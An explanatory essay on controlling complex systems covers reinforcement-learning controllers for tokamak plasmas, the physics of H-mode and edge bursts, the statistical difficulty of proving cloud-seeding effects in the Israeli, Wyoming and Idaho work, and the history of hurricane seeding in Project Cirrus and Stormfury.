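Operators can also reduce the danger by ending a discharge before the plasma becomes unstable, but shutting down is risky because lowering the current often brings the plasma closer to several stability limits. In a recent high-performance campaign at JET, a large tokamak in England, most disruptions happened during shutdown. Raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

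These figures come from *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to design better shutdowns for TCV. Its model combined physics equations with neural networks, so it could learn from only 311 past shutdowns, five of them in the high-performance range. The model simulated about 10,000 shutdowns a second on one graphics processor. The reinforcement learning algorithm chose schedules in advance for the beam power and for the plasma's current, height and width, and the machine's usual feedback system then tried to follow them.

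The original shutdown schedule had led to disruptions at about 80 kiloamperes, with 4 kilojoules of energy still in the plasma. The goal was to reach 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules before any disruption. The experiment took nine discharges, including two spent fixing a software problem. In one early discharge, a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased the growth rate of the vertical instability about tenfold, and the plasma disrupted. The researchers added such errors to the training, and the last five discharges all ended at low current and energy. Two of these started at 170 kiloamperes, 20% above the earlier level, in conditions for which the team had no shutdown data. One of them also lost beam power and began its shutdown with a tearing mode, but still ended safely.

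The energy left at the end was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance shutdowns, but Wang and colleagues caution that the samples are small and that conditions in a tokamak drift over time. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert using the same fast model might have found similar ones.

Controllers for the start of a discharge are less developed. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one to build up a plasma in a simulation of EAST, a tokamak in Hefei. Across 1,024 targets, it formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end in 58%. At the highest target currents, only 28% lasted to the end. The researchers believe many of those targets are not feasible without extra heating.

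### How sheared flow breaks up eddies

Even a plasma free of large instabilities loses heat through turbulence. Turbulent eddies carry hot plasma outwards and cooler plasma inwards, and nobody can cancel them one by one. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, DIII-D's sensors can measure turbulence every microsecond, but its beams take about 10 milliseconds to change the heating. If an eddy lasts 20 microseconds, about 500 eddy lifetimes pass before the heating changes.

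Sheared flow, in which neighbouring layers of plasma move at different speeds, can weaken all the eddies at once. If the flow speed changes at a rate s (in metres per second per metre) across an eddy of width w, the eddy's inner and outer edges slide apart at a speed of s·w. Over the eddy's natural lifetime τ, they move s·w·τ apart. If s·τ is greater than about 1, the shear stretches the eddy by more than its own width within that lifetime, and the eddy tilts, thins and breaks up.

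For example, if the flow speed differs by 1 kilometre per second across an eddy 1 centimetre wide, the shear rate is 100,000 per second. In 20 microseconds, the two edges slide 2 centimetres apart, twice the eddy's original width.

Smaller eddies carry heat in shorter steps. If each eddy moves heat by its own width w in a random direction during its lifetime τ, the heat spreads at a rate D ≈ w²/τ. Halving the width without changing the lifetime reduces D to a quarter, from 5 square metres per second in the example to 1.25.

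Shear often causes turbulence in ordinary fluids, but in a tokamak it can do more to break up eddies than to feed them, because differences in temperature and density supply most of the turbulence's energy. The flow comes largely from an electric field that points across the plasma's surfaces. An electric field E at right angles to a magnetic field B makes the plasma drift at a speed of E/B. At 2 tesla, the speed difference in the example requires the electric field to change by 2 kilovolts per metre across the centimetre.

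### The high-confinement mode

In 1982, Fritz Wagner and colleagues found a way to reduce turbulence on a large scale in ASDEX, a tokamak in Garching, near Munich. When they raised the heating power above a threshold, the plasma suddenly entered a state in which it held its energy about twice as long, which became known as the high-confinement mode, or H-mode.

Physicists measure the improvement with the energy confinement time, τ_E. In a steady plasma, τ_E = W/P, where W is the stored thermal energy and P is the heating power. A plasma that stores 1 megajoule under 10 megawatts of heating has a confinement time of 0.1 seconds. If the confinement time doubles, the same heating sustains 2 megajoules.

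Most of the change happens in a thin layer at the edge, where turbulence falls and the pressure rises steeply towards the interior. In the usual explanation, strong heating steepens the pressure gradient, which strengthens the electric field and the sheared flow. The shear reduces turbulence, so less heat escapes and the gradient steepens further. This self-reinforcing process would explain why the change is so abrupt, although physicists still debate what triggers it.

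Operators change only the heating, and the eddies' average size and strength change in response, much as weak electric pulses act on heart tissue without following each wave. But in the model by Wang and colleagues, the plasma leaves H-mode when heating falls below a level that depends on the plasma's density and size. One of their 170-kiloampere plasmas left H-mode earlier than predicted, partly because of errors in controlling its shape.

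H-mode is also easier to verify than most attempts to change a chaotic system's statistics, because the improvement is large and appears within a single discharge, and operators can reproduce it by crossing the threshold again.

Operators can also create similar barriers deeper inside the plasma. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator to produce these internal barriers while holding a target pressure. On the real machine, the controller used profiles of temperature and safety factor to adjust the beams and microwaves every 50 milliseconds.

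### Bursts at the edge

The pressure gradient at the edge of an H-mode plasma is steep. When the gradient and the current it drives become too large, the edge becomes unstable and expels a burst of heat and particles. The gradient then builds up again until the next burst. Each burst, called an edge-localised mode (ELM), can expel several per cent of the plasma's energy within about a millisecond. Present machines usually withstand ELMs, but in a reactor the size of ITER, large ones could quickly wear out the wall.

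Operators can prevent bursts by applying a small additional magnetic field with coils around the plasma. The uneven field lets particles leak out steadily, which keeps the gradient below the unstable level. Operators can also fire in pellets of frozen fuel to trigger frequent small bursts before a large one builds up. The added field weakens confinement somewhat, and the pellet method still exposes the wall to bursts.

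A third option is quiescent H-mode, in which steady fluctuations at the edge carry particles out and normally prevent bursts. Isolated bursts still occur in one version of this mode on DIII-D, and physicists do not yet understand why. Researchers trained a neural network on data from more than a decade of DIII-D experiments to predict these bursts from measurements that include turbulence. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the network's median warning time is about 100 milliseconds, and it runs in 0.2 milliseconds. It sends the predicted risk to a separate control program, which determines how to adjust the actuators.

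## Seeding clouds to make rain and snow

Cloud seeding is an open-loop intervention, in which operators check whether a cloud looks suitable, release a chemical into it and wait. Unlike the operators of a fusion machine, they cannot surround the system with sensors, correct it thousands of times a second or repeat the experiment the same day. Their aim is statistical, to produce more precipitation over a season than would have fallen anyway. Scientists now have a good account of how seeding makes snow in the right kind of cloud, but they remain uncertain how much water it adds over a season.

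Cloud seeding dates from the 1940s, when scientists found in the laboratory that dry ice or silver iodide could turn cloud water into ice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, traces the later history in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024). The US government paid for extensive field research but cut the funding in the 1980s because the results were inconclusive. Local agencies, companies and other countries carried on. By 2015 at least 50 countries had weather modification programmes, and China reportedly spent $2 billion on its programme between 2014 and 2021. Nine US states had active seeding programmes in 2024.

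### How silver iodide brings water out of a cloud

Cloud droplets can stay liquid far below 0°C, a state called supercooled. A droplet freezes when its molecules line up as ice, which rarely happens above about −40°C without a solid particle to start on. Some natural dust can start the freezing, but few dust particles do so just below 0°C, so winter clouds over mountains often contain supercooled water. The droplets are too small to fall, so much of this water can pass over the mountains without reaching the ground.

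Seeding supplies the missing particles, and the rest follows in steps:

1. Operators release silver iodide in or upwind of the cloud from aircraft, drones or burners on the ground. Its crystals have a structure close to that of ice.
2. Where the cloud is cold enough, ice forms on the particles. Operators usually look for temperatures of about −8°C or below, although some ice can form at −5°C.
3. The new crystals grow at the expense of the droplets. At −10°C, air that is just moist enough to keep droplets from evaporating contains about 10% more vapour than ice needs. Vapour settles on the crystals, and the droplets evaporate to replace it. Crystals also collide with droplets, which freeze onto them.
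4. The crystals become heavy enough to fall as snow. If the air below is warm, they melt and arrive as rain.

Researchers in the Swiss project CLOUDLAB observed the middle steps at close range. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* (Ramelli et al., 2024) describes how they burned a flare on a drone in low winter cloud, 1 to 4 kilometres upwind of their instruments. At −5.2°C the seeding produced up to 2,000 ice crystals per litre of air, and at times the crystals used up all the liquid water.

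A small amount of seeding material can produce a very large amount of rain or snow. Rainmaker, an American seeding company, estimates in its *Validation Report* that 374 grams of silver iodide brought down 71,000 cubic metres of water in Alaska in August 2026, or about 190 tonnes per gram. This is possible because supercooled water is already prone to freeze, and a silver iodide particle only starts the process, much as a weak pulse can set off a full electrical wave in rested heart muscle. The large effect does not come from the exponential growth of small differences, as it would in a chaotic system.

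Seeding has low control authority, however, because silver iodide can only release water that a suitable cloud already holds and would not have dropped by itself. Seeding therefore cannot help during a dry spell with clear skies, and it does little for a cloud with plenty of natural ice, because that ice is already turning the liquid into snow. According to GAO, operators find suitable clouds hard to identify because radar does not show supercooled water well and forecast models may wrongly predict where it is and how long it will last.

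Operators also seed summer clouds, sometimes with salt particles that attract water and help small droplets merge into raindrops. The World Meteorological Organization considers the chain of events in winter mountain clouds reasonably well understood, but finds substantial uncertainty about summer clouds. Most of the good evidence therefore concerns winter storms.

### Why a small increase is hard to detect

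Evaluators have to estimate how much rain or snow would have fallen without seeding, which is hard because natural precipitation varies from storm to storm by far more than seeding could plausibly change it.

To estimate how many storms evaluators need, suppose they compare the snowfall in each seeded area with an expected amount, perhaps based on a similar unseeded area nearby. Because the expected amount is imperfect, the comparison for a single storm is typically wrong by 50%. Averaging over n storms reduces this error to 50%/√n, the standard error.

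Evaluators usually want no more than a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, which requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, which adds another 0.84. The true effect therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors in size. For an effect of 5%:

2.8 × 50% / √n = 5%, so √n = 28 and n = 784

The trial needs about 780 storms. With 25 suitable storms a year, it would last 31 years. The number rises with the square of the precision required:

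| True increase in precipitation | Storms needed at 50% scatter |
|---|---|
| 20% | 49 |
| 10% | 196 |
| 5% | 784 |
| 3% | 2,178 |

Even these numbers apply only to an efficient design, such as the crossover trial, in which a random draw decides which of two neighbouring areas to seed in each storm and the other serves as the comparison. Any permanent difference between the areas cancels out because they keep switching roles. If the evaluators instead compare seeded and unseeded storms in a single area, each group contains only half the storms and both averages are uncertain. The trial then needs four times as many storms, or more than 3,100 for a 5% effect.

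Better estimates of natural precipitation greatly reduce the number of storms needed. Cutting the scatter from 50% to 25% would lower that number from 784 to 196. But the estimate must not depend on seeding, so silver iodide that drifts into the comparison area can spoil it.

### The Israeli experiments

For decades Israel seemed to have the best evidence that seeding works. Its first two large experiments used random assignment and showed statistically significant increases in rainfall. The table follows the history in *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if seeding had no effect.

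| Experiment | Years | Sample | Estimated change in rainfall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel 1, north and centre | 1961–67 | 364 days | +15% | 0.009 |
| Israel 2, north | 1969–75 | 388 days | +13% | 0.028 |
| Israel 3, south | 1975–95 | – | No benefit | – |
| Israel 4, basin of Lake Kinneret | 2013–20 | 206 units of one or two days | +1.8% | 0.40 |

Israel 1 was a crossover trial between the north and the centre of the country. The published result of Israel 2 came from the north alone and relied on the coast, upwind of the seeding aircraft, to represent natural rainfall. Its evaluators used a double ratio:

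DR = (Rₛ / Rᵤ) / (Cₛ / Cᵤ)

Here R is the average rainfall in the target area, C is the average in the comparison area, and s and u mark seeded and unseeded days. A value of 1.13 means that the ratio of rainfall on seeded days to rainfall on unseeded days was 13% higher in the target area than in the comparison area. Based on these results, Israel routinely seeded clouds in the north from 1975 to 2013.

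Doubts began when Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990), in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, also analysed Israel 2's southern target and found an apparent loss of rain there as strong as the northern gain. They could not tell whether seeding had opposite effects in the two regions or whether chance had produced one or both results. Chance could easily produce this pattern in a crossover trial. If the days drawn for seeding the north happened to be wetter across the whole country, seeding would seem to increase rain in the north and reduce it in the south, which went unseeded on those days.

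Rangno and Hobbs (1995) proposed in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* that both early successes could have been "lucky draws". They noted that Israel 2 had no overall effect under its original crossover design, and reported similar rises in rainfall in neighbouring countries where nobody was seeding.

Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, found a likely explanation in the weather maps. During Israel 2, deep low-pressure systems were more common on seeded days, and their stronger westerly winds carried rain further inland, which raises inland rainfall relative to the coast with or without silver iodide. The double ratio was 1.13 in the northern target, slightly lower than the 1.15 in a comparable area further south that was unseeded on those days. Over the period from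 1949 to 2007, the northern ratio was 1.00.

The long-run figure is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because after 1975 operators left days unseeded for reasons such as equipment failure or unsuitable weather. Other scientists argued that air pollution had reduced mountain rainfall and so hidden a real benefit from seeding, but Levin's group disputed this. Measurements of Israeli clouds in the 1990s also cast doubt on seeding. They often found more than 100 natural ice crystals per litre at −10°C, over ten times as many as earlier researchers had reported, and silver iodide is much less useful in clouds that already contain so much ice.

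### Israel 4

The Israel Water Authority paid for a new randomized trial to settle the question. Staff decided whether the weather was suitable before opening an envelope with the instruction to seed or not. On seeding days they used an aircraft and 16 ground generators.

The evaluators replaced coastal rainfall with a computer forecast of rain in the target area that left out any effect of seeding. The forecast had a correlation of 0.85 with actual rainfall on unseeded days, while coastal rainfall had a correlation of 0.65 across the experiment. In a simple linear comparison, that roughly halves the unexplained variance and therefore the number of days needed.

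Rainfall in the target averaged 15.77 millimetres per seeded unit and 13.27 millimetres per unseeded unit, a difference of 19%. But the forecasts were also 17% higher for the seeded units, because the random draw had given them wetter weather. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect of seeding to 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −11% to +16%.

Benjamini and colleagues had planned for about 300 units, enough to detect a 20% increase with 80% power. They stopped after seven of the planned eight years because, by then, even if the true increase were 25%, the final result would have had only about a 0.3% chance of being statistically significant. The Water Authority also ended routine seeding.

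Israel 4 does not rule out the 13% and 15% effects of the early experiments, since its confidence interval includes both, but it removes the evidence for assuming them. The reported uncertainty implies a scatter of about 50% per unit, the same as in the illustration above. With that much scatter, proving a 5% effect with the design of Israel 4 would take about a century.

The trial tested routine seeding rather than the most that seeding could achieve. The aircraft reached only a small fraction of the clouds it might have treated. The team also left out days with a forecast of less than 2 millimetres of rain, when seeding would not have been worth the cost. However, studies of cloud physics suggest that seeding works best when clouds produce little rain naturally.

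### Wyoming's crossover trial

The US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2003 and concluded that there was still no "convincing proof" that weather modification worked. Busto and Kowalski (2015), in *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program*, a memo to Colorado's water board, complain that many readers overlooked a sentence in the same section of the council's report that mentioned "strong suggestions" of a positive effect in winter mountain clouds. The council recommended a large experiment with modern instruments, and Wyoming set out to run one.

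The programme lasted nine years and cost $14 million. A contractor did the seeding, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) evaluated it independently. Over six winters, from 2008 to 2014, whenever conditions were right, a random draw determined which of two neighbouring mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow or the Sierra Madre, would be seeded. Ground generators then released silver iodide for four hours, and snow gauges in both ranges measured the snowfall. Staff who did not know which range was seeded checked the gauge data.

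The planners expected 65 to 70 cases a year, which would have let them detect an increase of 15% and possibly 10%. They got 154 cases in all. After they removed 23 with unreliable gauge data and 13 with too few working generators, 118 remained. If the scatter were 50%, as in the earlier illustration, 118 storms would be enough to reliably detect an increase of about 13%, but not one of 5%.

The planned analysis gave an increase of 3%, with a p-value of 0.28. If seeding did nothing, chance would still produce an increase of at least 3% in about 28 of every 100 such trials. The result therefore neither demonstrates an effect nor rules out a modest one. Both the trial's summary and an opinion column in High Country News instead present the p-value as a 28% probability that chance explains the result.

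### How 3% became 5 to 15%

The evaluators arrived at the publicly reported figure of 5 to 15% by combining the planned result with computer simulations and several analyses they had not specified in advance.

| Analysis | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Planned analysis of 118 cases | 3% |
| Without 21 cases in which instruments detected silver iodide in the other range | 4% |
| Without 18 cases in which a model simulated extra snow in the other range | 9% |
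| Only the 62 cases with at least 27 generator hours | 17% |
| Simulations of the cases from three winters | 10–15% |

There were sensible reasons for these choices. The Sierra Madre lies upwind of the Medicine Bow, and silver iodide released there sometimes reached the Medicine Bow when that range was meant to be the unseeded comparison. Extra snow in the comparison area makes seeding look less effective than it is. Running few generators could weaken the effect itself, because less silver iodide reaches the cloud.

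But the evaluators chose these divisions after seeing the data, and each additional division makes it more likely that a large number will appear by chance. The summary attached by Busto and Kowalski acknowledges that the later results do not count as statistically significant. The cases with many generator hours may also have differed in other ways, since wind direction helped determine how many generators ran.

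The simulations are not fully independent support either, because the same modelling work that gave 10 to 15% also selected the 18 cases whose removal raised the estimate to 9%. If the model exaggerates the effect of seeding, both figures are suspect. The model performed reasonably well in most cases, but it got the timing of supercooled water wrong in about a third of them.

An Australian trial gives some support to the argument about generators. Its planned analysis found an increase of 4%, and a later analysis restricted to well-seeded cases found about 14%. Two trials with the same pattern are more persuasive than one, but testing the pattern requires a new trial that fixes the threshold for well-seeded cases beforehand. An aircraft study in Wyoming shows the risk of relying on small samples. It estimated increases of up to 25% from seven light storms, but two more years of measurements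 did not reproduce an effect of that size.

Insurance Journal's *Cloud Seeding Can Increase Snowpack, Says Wyoming Study* (2014) reported that seeding could increase mountain snowfall "by up to 15 percent a year", but left out the conditions on the evaluators' estimate of 5 to 15%. That estimate applied only to suitable storms that received enough silver iodide, and such storms produced about 30% of the winter snow in the two mountain ranges. Seeding all of them would therefore add 1.5 to 4.5% to the season's snow.

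The expected gain in river water is even smaller, because much of the river's catchment lies outside the seeded area. The evaluators calculated that seeding would increase Wyoming's contribution to the North Platte River's flow by 0.4 to 3.7%. In their middle example, a 10% effect over 60% of the area would add 7,100 acre-feet (about 8.8 million cubic metres) a year, or 1.8% of the flow.

At the lower of two cost estimates, the extra water would cost $27 to $214 per acre-foot. Government agencies were selling limited amounts of water from nearby reservoirs at $30 and $75. Seeding might therefore be cheaper or more expensive than reservoir water, depending on the size of an effect that the trial could not measure precisely enough. According to High Country News, water agencies along the Colorado River nevertheless used the 5 to 15% figure to justify continuing or expanding their programmes.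 Dan Breed, NCAR's project scientist, considered the gains marginal and said of the river's shortage that seeding "won't solve the problem".

### Matching lines on the radar

In the winter of 2017, researchers in Idaho tried to follow the effect of individual releases of seeding material from the aircraft to the ground, instead of estimating an average effect from hundreds of storms. Their field campaign was called SNOWIE, short for Seeded and Natural Orographic Wintertime Clouds: the Idaho Experiment.

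The seeding aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, so each pass left a separate line of silver iodide that drifted downwind. Radar detected the ice crystals in a line once they grew large enough. In the clearest cases, the radar images showed a zigzag of lines that matched the flight pattern and moved with the wind. Natural snowfall would not be expected to form that shape, so the pattern helped to distinguish seeded snow from natural snow. A second aircraft and ground instruments took further measurements.

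This is much stronger evidence of causation than the Wyoming average. GAO describes SNOWIE as a direct observation of the whole sequence, from supercooled water to ice crystals to snow on the mountain. Sarah Tessendorf, an NCAR scientist on the project, told Meteorological Technology International that seeding definitely enhances snowfall "under the right conditions", but warned against reading too much into the results.

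Katja Friedrich of the University of Colorado Boulder and her colleagues then used radar to estimate how much snow had fallen in three of the cases. The amounts ranged from 100 acre-feet of water after 20 minutes of seeding to 275, almost three times as much, after 24 minutes.

### From one storm to a season

A seasonal yield depends on how many such opportunities a winter offers and how much each produces on average. It would take 26 events like the largest in Idaho, or 71 like the smallest, to produce the 7,100 acre-feet in the Wyoming example.

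The measured cases are a poor guide to that average. Analysts can pick out seeding lines most easily when little natural snow surrounds them. In a heavier storm, natural snow may hide the lines, and analysts then cannot tell from the radar how much snow seeding added, if any. An average over the visible cases leaves out these storms and the flights on which operators misjudged the cloud.

Some of the released water might also have fallen naturally further downwind. Simulations for the Wyoming programme put the net change outside the target areas at less than 0.5%, but the researchers had no measurements there to check this. Other studies suggest small increases or small decreases. Some of the extra snow never becomes usable water because it evaporates or returns to the air through plants.

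A seasonal estimate therefore still needs a comparison between seeded and unseeded storms, or a model tested against such comparisons. SNOWIE's measurements can help improve the models. They also make a trial easier to design, since they show which clouds to choose and where to expect the snow.

### The Government Accountability Office's assessment

Seven years after the Idaho campaign, GAO still found estimates of extra precipitation ranging from 0 to 20% in the studies it reviewed. It noted that nobody could explain why the estimates for winter clouds vary so widely. The World Meteorological Organization gave no range for summer clouds. One evaluation of a North Dakota programme, covering 1977 to 2018, reported an average increase of 3%, but seven of its nine comparisons did not establish an effect.

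Percentages can mislead even when they are correct. In GAO's example, seeding adds 0.2 inches of precipitation to each of two storms. That is a 200% increase for the storm that would have produced 0.1 inches naturally, but only 20% for the one that would have produced 1 inch. The amount of added water is the same, so some of the people GAO interviewed preferred to report volumes.

GAO also found weaknesses in how operators judge their results. Some contracts measure success by the number of seeding operations and require no independent evaluation. Operators who evaluate their own work may have an interest in good results, which help them keep their contracts. One researcher told GAO that some operators may report only positive results, without modelling or observations to support them.

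Cloud seeding operators must report their activities to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) concluded that the agency was not fully meeting its duty to give the public useful and complete information. Karen Howard, the study's director, told the Arizona Daily Star that "we have no estimate" of how much new water seeding could provide in the Colorado River Basin, where several states and cities pay for it.

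### Drones and company figures in 2026

Rainmaker, a company that seeds clouds from drones, uses the Idaho approach commercially. In 2026 it reported, by its own count, 82 radar signatures of seeding and 143 million gallons of additional water. That is about 440 acre-feet, or 1.6 times the volume in the largest of the three Idaho cases. If all the water came from the seeding that left those 82 signatures, the average was a little over 5 acre-feet per signature.

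According to the company's report on its Alaska operation, two drones released 19 flares in seven groups over the Kenai Peninsula during about three hours on the night of 22–23 August. After each group, analysts searched the radar images downwind for a new patch of precipitation that moved with the wind and grew as seeded ice should. They found one every time, 17 to 40 minutes after release, and followed each for 42 to 98 minutes.

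Seven patches after seven releases are good evidence that seeding caused at least some of them. The evidence would be stronger if the analysts, who outlined the patches by hand amid natural precipitation, had not known when and where the drones released silver iodide. The report also describes no similar search at times or places without seeding, which would show how often natural patches pass the same test.

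The amount of water is less certain than the cause. Rainmaker gives 45 to 65 acre-feet as its estimate, with a mean of 57.6. To get from the strength of the radar echo, Z, to a snowfall rate, S, it used 27 versions of the formula

Z = a·Sᵇ

with different values of a and b, because the relationship depends on the size and shape of the crystals. The range of 45 to 65 covers only the middle half of the 27 results. The middle 90% runs from 41.7 to 89.4 acre-feet.

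Even the wider range accounts only for the choice of formula. It leaves out errors in the radar's calibration and the hand-drawn outlines, as well as any changes in the precipitation below the lowest radar beam, which was at least about 1,800 metres above sea level. The report gives no rain-gauge measurements of the extra water. The estimate could also be too low, because several patches were still large when they moved out of good radar coverage.

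The allowance for natural precipitation matters just as much. The company made it by subtracting 5 decibels from every echo. Because decibels are logarithmic, this divides the calculated snowfall rate by about 1.7 to 1.8 instead of removing a fixed amount of natural snow. Subtracting 8 decibels would have lowered the total by more than a quarter. The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how much would have fallen without seeding, the same unknown that complicated the trials in Israel and Wyoming.

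Rainmaker says its calculation is similar to the one Friedrich's group used for SNOWIE, but Friedrich has voiced doubts about the company's claims. An independent group could test those claims by placing gauges under the expected path of the snow and having analysts examine radar images without knowing which storms the company had seeded. Counting every attempt, including any that left no visible patch, would bring the result closer to a seasonal yield.

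Utah is an obvious place for such a test because, according to GAO, it spends more on seeding than any other state, with $12 million in one-time funding approved in 2023 and $5 million a year after that. The state's SNOWSCAPE programme could provide an independent check if it chooses at random which storms to seed and publishes its failures as well as its successes. If the results scatter as much as they did in Israel, confirming a 5% increase would still take many winters, unless better forecasts of natural snowfall reduce the scatter.

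## Trying to weaken hurricanes

Scientists first seeded a hurricane in October 1947, less than a year after Vincent Schaefer of General Electric (GE) made snow fall from a natural cloud by dropping dry ice into it. Between 1961 and 1971, American researchers seeded four more hurricanes with silver iodide, hoping to weaken the wind rather than produce rain. Some early results looked like successes, but researchers later found a better explanation from measurements in unseeded hurricanes.

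### Project Cirrus and the Savannah hurricane

The 1947 flight was part of Project Cirrus, a joint programme of GE and the US military. According to NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, the planners chose a hurricane that had crossed Florida and was moving out to sea, where they expected it to harm nobody. About 670 kilometres east of Jacksonville, the crew of a B-17 bomber dropped 36 kilograms of crushed dry ice along a line about 160 kilometres long, and another 45 kilograms into a single cloud top. They seeded only the outer clouds because they lacked the equipment to find the eye safely.

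When the scientists returned the next day, they had to search for the storm. It had turned sharply left, and its centre was about 160 kilometres west of where they expected. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia, killing one person and causing $2 million in damage. Residents threatened to sue, and Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who led the project, announced that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course.

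Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, disagreed and asked three of his staff to look for an unseeded hurricane with a similar track. They found one, which showed that a hurricane could make such a turn by itself, but not that this one had. The timing is stronger evidence, because the storm had begun to turn before the aircraft seeded it, according to Marquardt (2016) in *Benchmarks* and the University of Texas Marine Science Institute's *Bad Seeds*. Seeding a few outer clouds with dry ice also could hardly have moved the hurricane 160 kilometres by the next day, since errors in the position of a large weather system take days to double.

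At the time, nobody could rule out that the seeding had changed the storm's course. The crews had watched the treated clouds only briefly, and forecasts were too poor to establish where the storm would have gone without the dry ice. Langmuir was just as confident about the benefits of seeding, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, he wrote in 1948 that there was a reasonable chance of abolishing most hurricane damage within one or two years. But the public reaction kept scientists away from hurricane seeding for more than a decade, apart from a discreet equipment test in 1958.

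### The idea behind Project Stormfury

After researchers seeded Hurricane Esther in 1961, the Navy and the Weather Bureau set up Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. Its target was the eyewall, the ring of tall thunderstorms around a hurricane's calm eye, where the strongest winds blow. The researchers hoped to replace this ring with a wider one in four steps:

1. Aircraft drop silver iodide into the clouds just outside the eyewall, where it makes supercooled water freeze.
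2. Freezing releases heat, which warms the air in these clouds and makes them grow.
3. The growing clouds take in moist air that would otherwise have fed the eyewall.
4. The old eyewall weakens, and a new one forms further from the centre, with slower winds.

The winds slow down because air speeds up as it spirals towards the centre, as a skater does when pulling in their arms, and air that stops farther out speeds up less. If the air kept all its angular momentum, its speed times its distance from the centre would stay constant, so air that stopped at 25 kilometres instead of 20 would blow 20% more slowly. Friction removes some of the angular momentum on the way in, so the real reduction would be smaller. But damage rises steeply with wind speed, so even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile, as NOAA notes.

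Simpson suggested in *Experiments in Hurricane Modification* (1964) that seeding might start a "self-sustaining chain of events", in which case a small intervention would be enough. Later computer simulations were less encouraging. Rosenthal and Moss found in *Numerical Experiments of Relevance to Project STORMFURY* that the added heating had to continue until the new eyewall had formed.

To avoid another Savannah, the project seeded a hurricane only if its centre had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 24 hours. This rule left few candidates. According to the U.S. Navy and ESSA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), the project's annual report for 1969, only 34 hurricanes would have qualified in the main seeding seasons of the previous 16 years, and none in 1967 or 1968. (ESSA, the Environmental Science Services Administration, was NOAA's predecessor.)

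### The storms they seeded

The annual report gives these results for the six days of seeding up to 1969:

| Storm and date | Rounds of seeding | Change in maximum wind |
|---|---|---|
| Esther, 16 September 1961 | 1 | −10% |
| Esther, 17 September 1961 | 1 | None; silver iodide apparently missed the clouds |
| Beulah, 23 August 1963 | 1 | None; silver iodide apparently missed the clouds |
| Beulah, 24 August 1963 | 1 | −14% |
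| Debbie, 18 August 1969 | 5 | −31% |
| Debbie, 20 August 1969 | 5 | −15% |

Seeding Hurricane Ginger in 1971 brought the total to eight days but produced no further decrease of this size. The researchers attributed the four days without a response to badly executed seeding or unsuitable storms. They had a good physical reason for two of those days, because the silver iodide never entered the clouds it was meant to freeze. But any treatment will look better than it is if researchers explain away its failures and accept its successes.

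Debbie was by far the most ambitious experiment. On each of the two days, five Navy jets entered the storm about two hours apart. Each dropped 208 burning canisters, starting near the strongest winds and moving outwards. The canisters dropped each day held a total of about 200 kilograms of silver iodide. Two research aircraft took turns crossing the storm at about 3,600 metres to measure the wind.

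On 18 August, Debbie's maximum wind fell from 98 knots (182 km/h) before the first seeding to 68 knots (126 km/h) five hours after the last. The storm then strengthened again, and on 20 August the maximum fell from 99 knots to 84. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the energy of the strongest winds fell by 52% and 28%.

Cecil Gentry, the project's director, gave several other reasons to credit the seeding. Debbie's central pressure rose on 18 August at a rate matched in only 9% of 502 comparable periods in other storms. A computer model had also predicted that seeding would reduce the wind at sea level by 15%. However, the modeller took the amount of heat released by seeding from Gentry's estimate, so the prediction was not evidence that the clouds contained enough supercooled water to release that much heat. The model also predicted a smaller drop at the altitude where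 the aircraft had measured the wind.

The radar evidence was harder to interpret. On 18 August the eye expanded suddenly a little over an hour after several of the seedings. This did not happen on 20 August, but analysts noticed that the long axis of the oval eye rotated more slowly after each seeding. Other researchers found no sudden changes in eye size like those of 18 August in three unseeded hurricanes, but the annual report does not compare the rotation with that in unseeded storms. No one had predicted that the rotation would change, and analysts who examine many features of a storm afterwards are likely to find something that coincides with the seeding.

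The project's advisory panel, whose five members included Edward Lorenz, found the results encouraging but warned that further analysis probably could not prove that seeding had weakened Debbie. It gave top priority to measuring water and ice in the eyewall, because the experiment depended on supercooled water being there, which nobody had shown. One aircraft was supposed to take these measurements in Debbie, but an engine fault kept it from climbing high enough, and the particle samplers also had technical problems.

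Public expectations were more optimistic than this advice. An August 1970 newspaper article, *Scientists’ Efforts To Modify Hurricanes*, reported that scientists believed they were close to a breakthrough and that success could come that year.

### What unseeded hurricanes do

In the late 1970s the researchers began studying unseeded hurricanes for comparison, using better-equipped aircraft. Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues reviewed the whole project in 1985. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarises their two main objections to the apparent successes: intense hurricanes often replace their eyewalls naturally, and hurricane clouds contain plenty of ice but little supercooled water.

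In a natural eyewall replacement, a second ring of thunderstorms forms outside the first and gradually contracts. According to NOAA, the maximum wind falls and the central pressure rises while the inner ring decays. Once the outer ring has replaced the inner one, the hurricane can regain its former strength or become stronger. Hurricane Andrew did so in 1992, just before it struck the Miami area.

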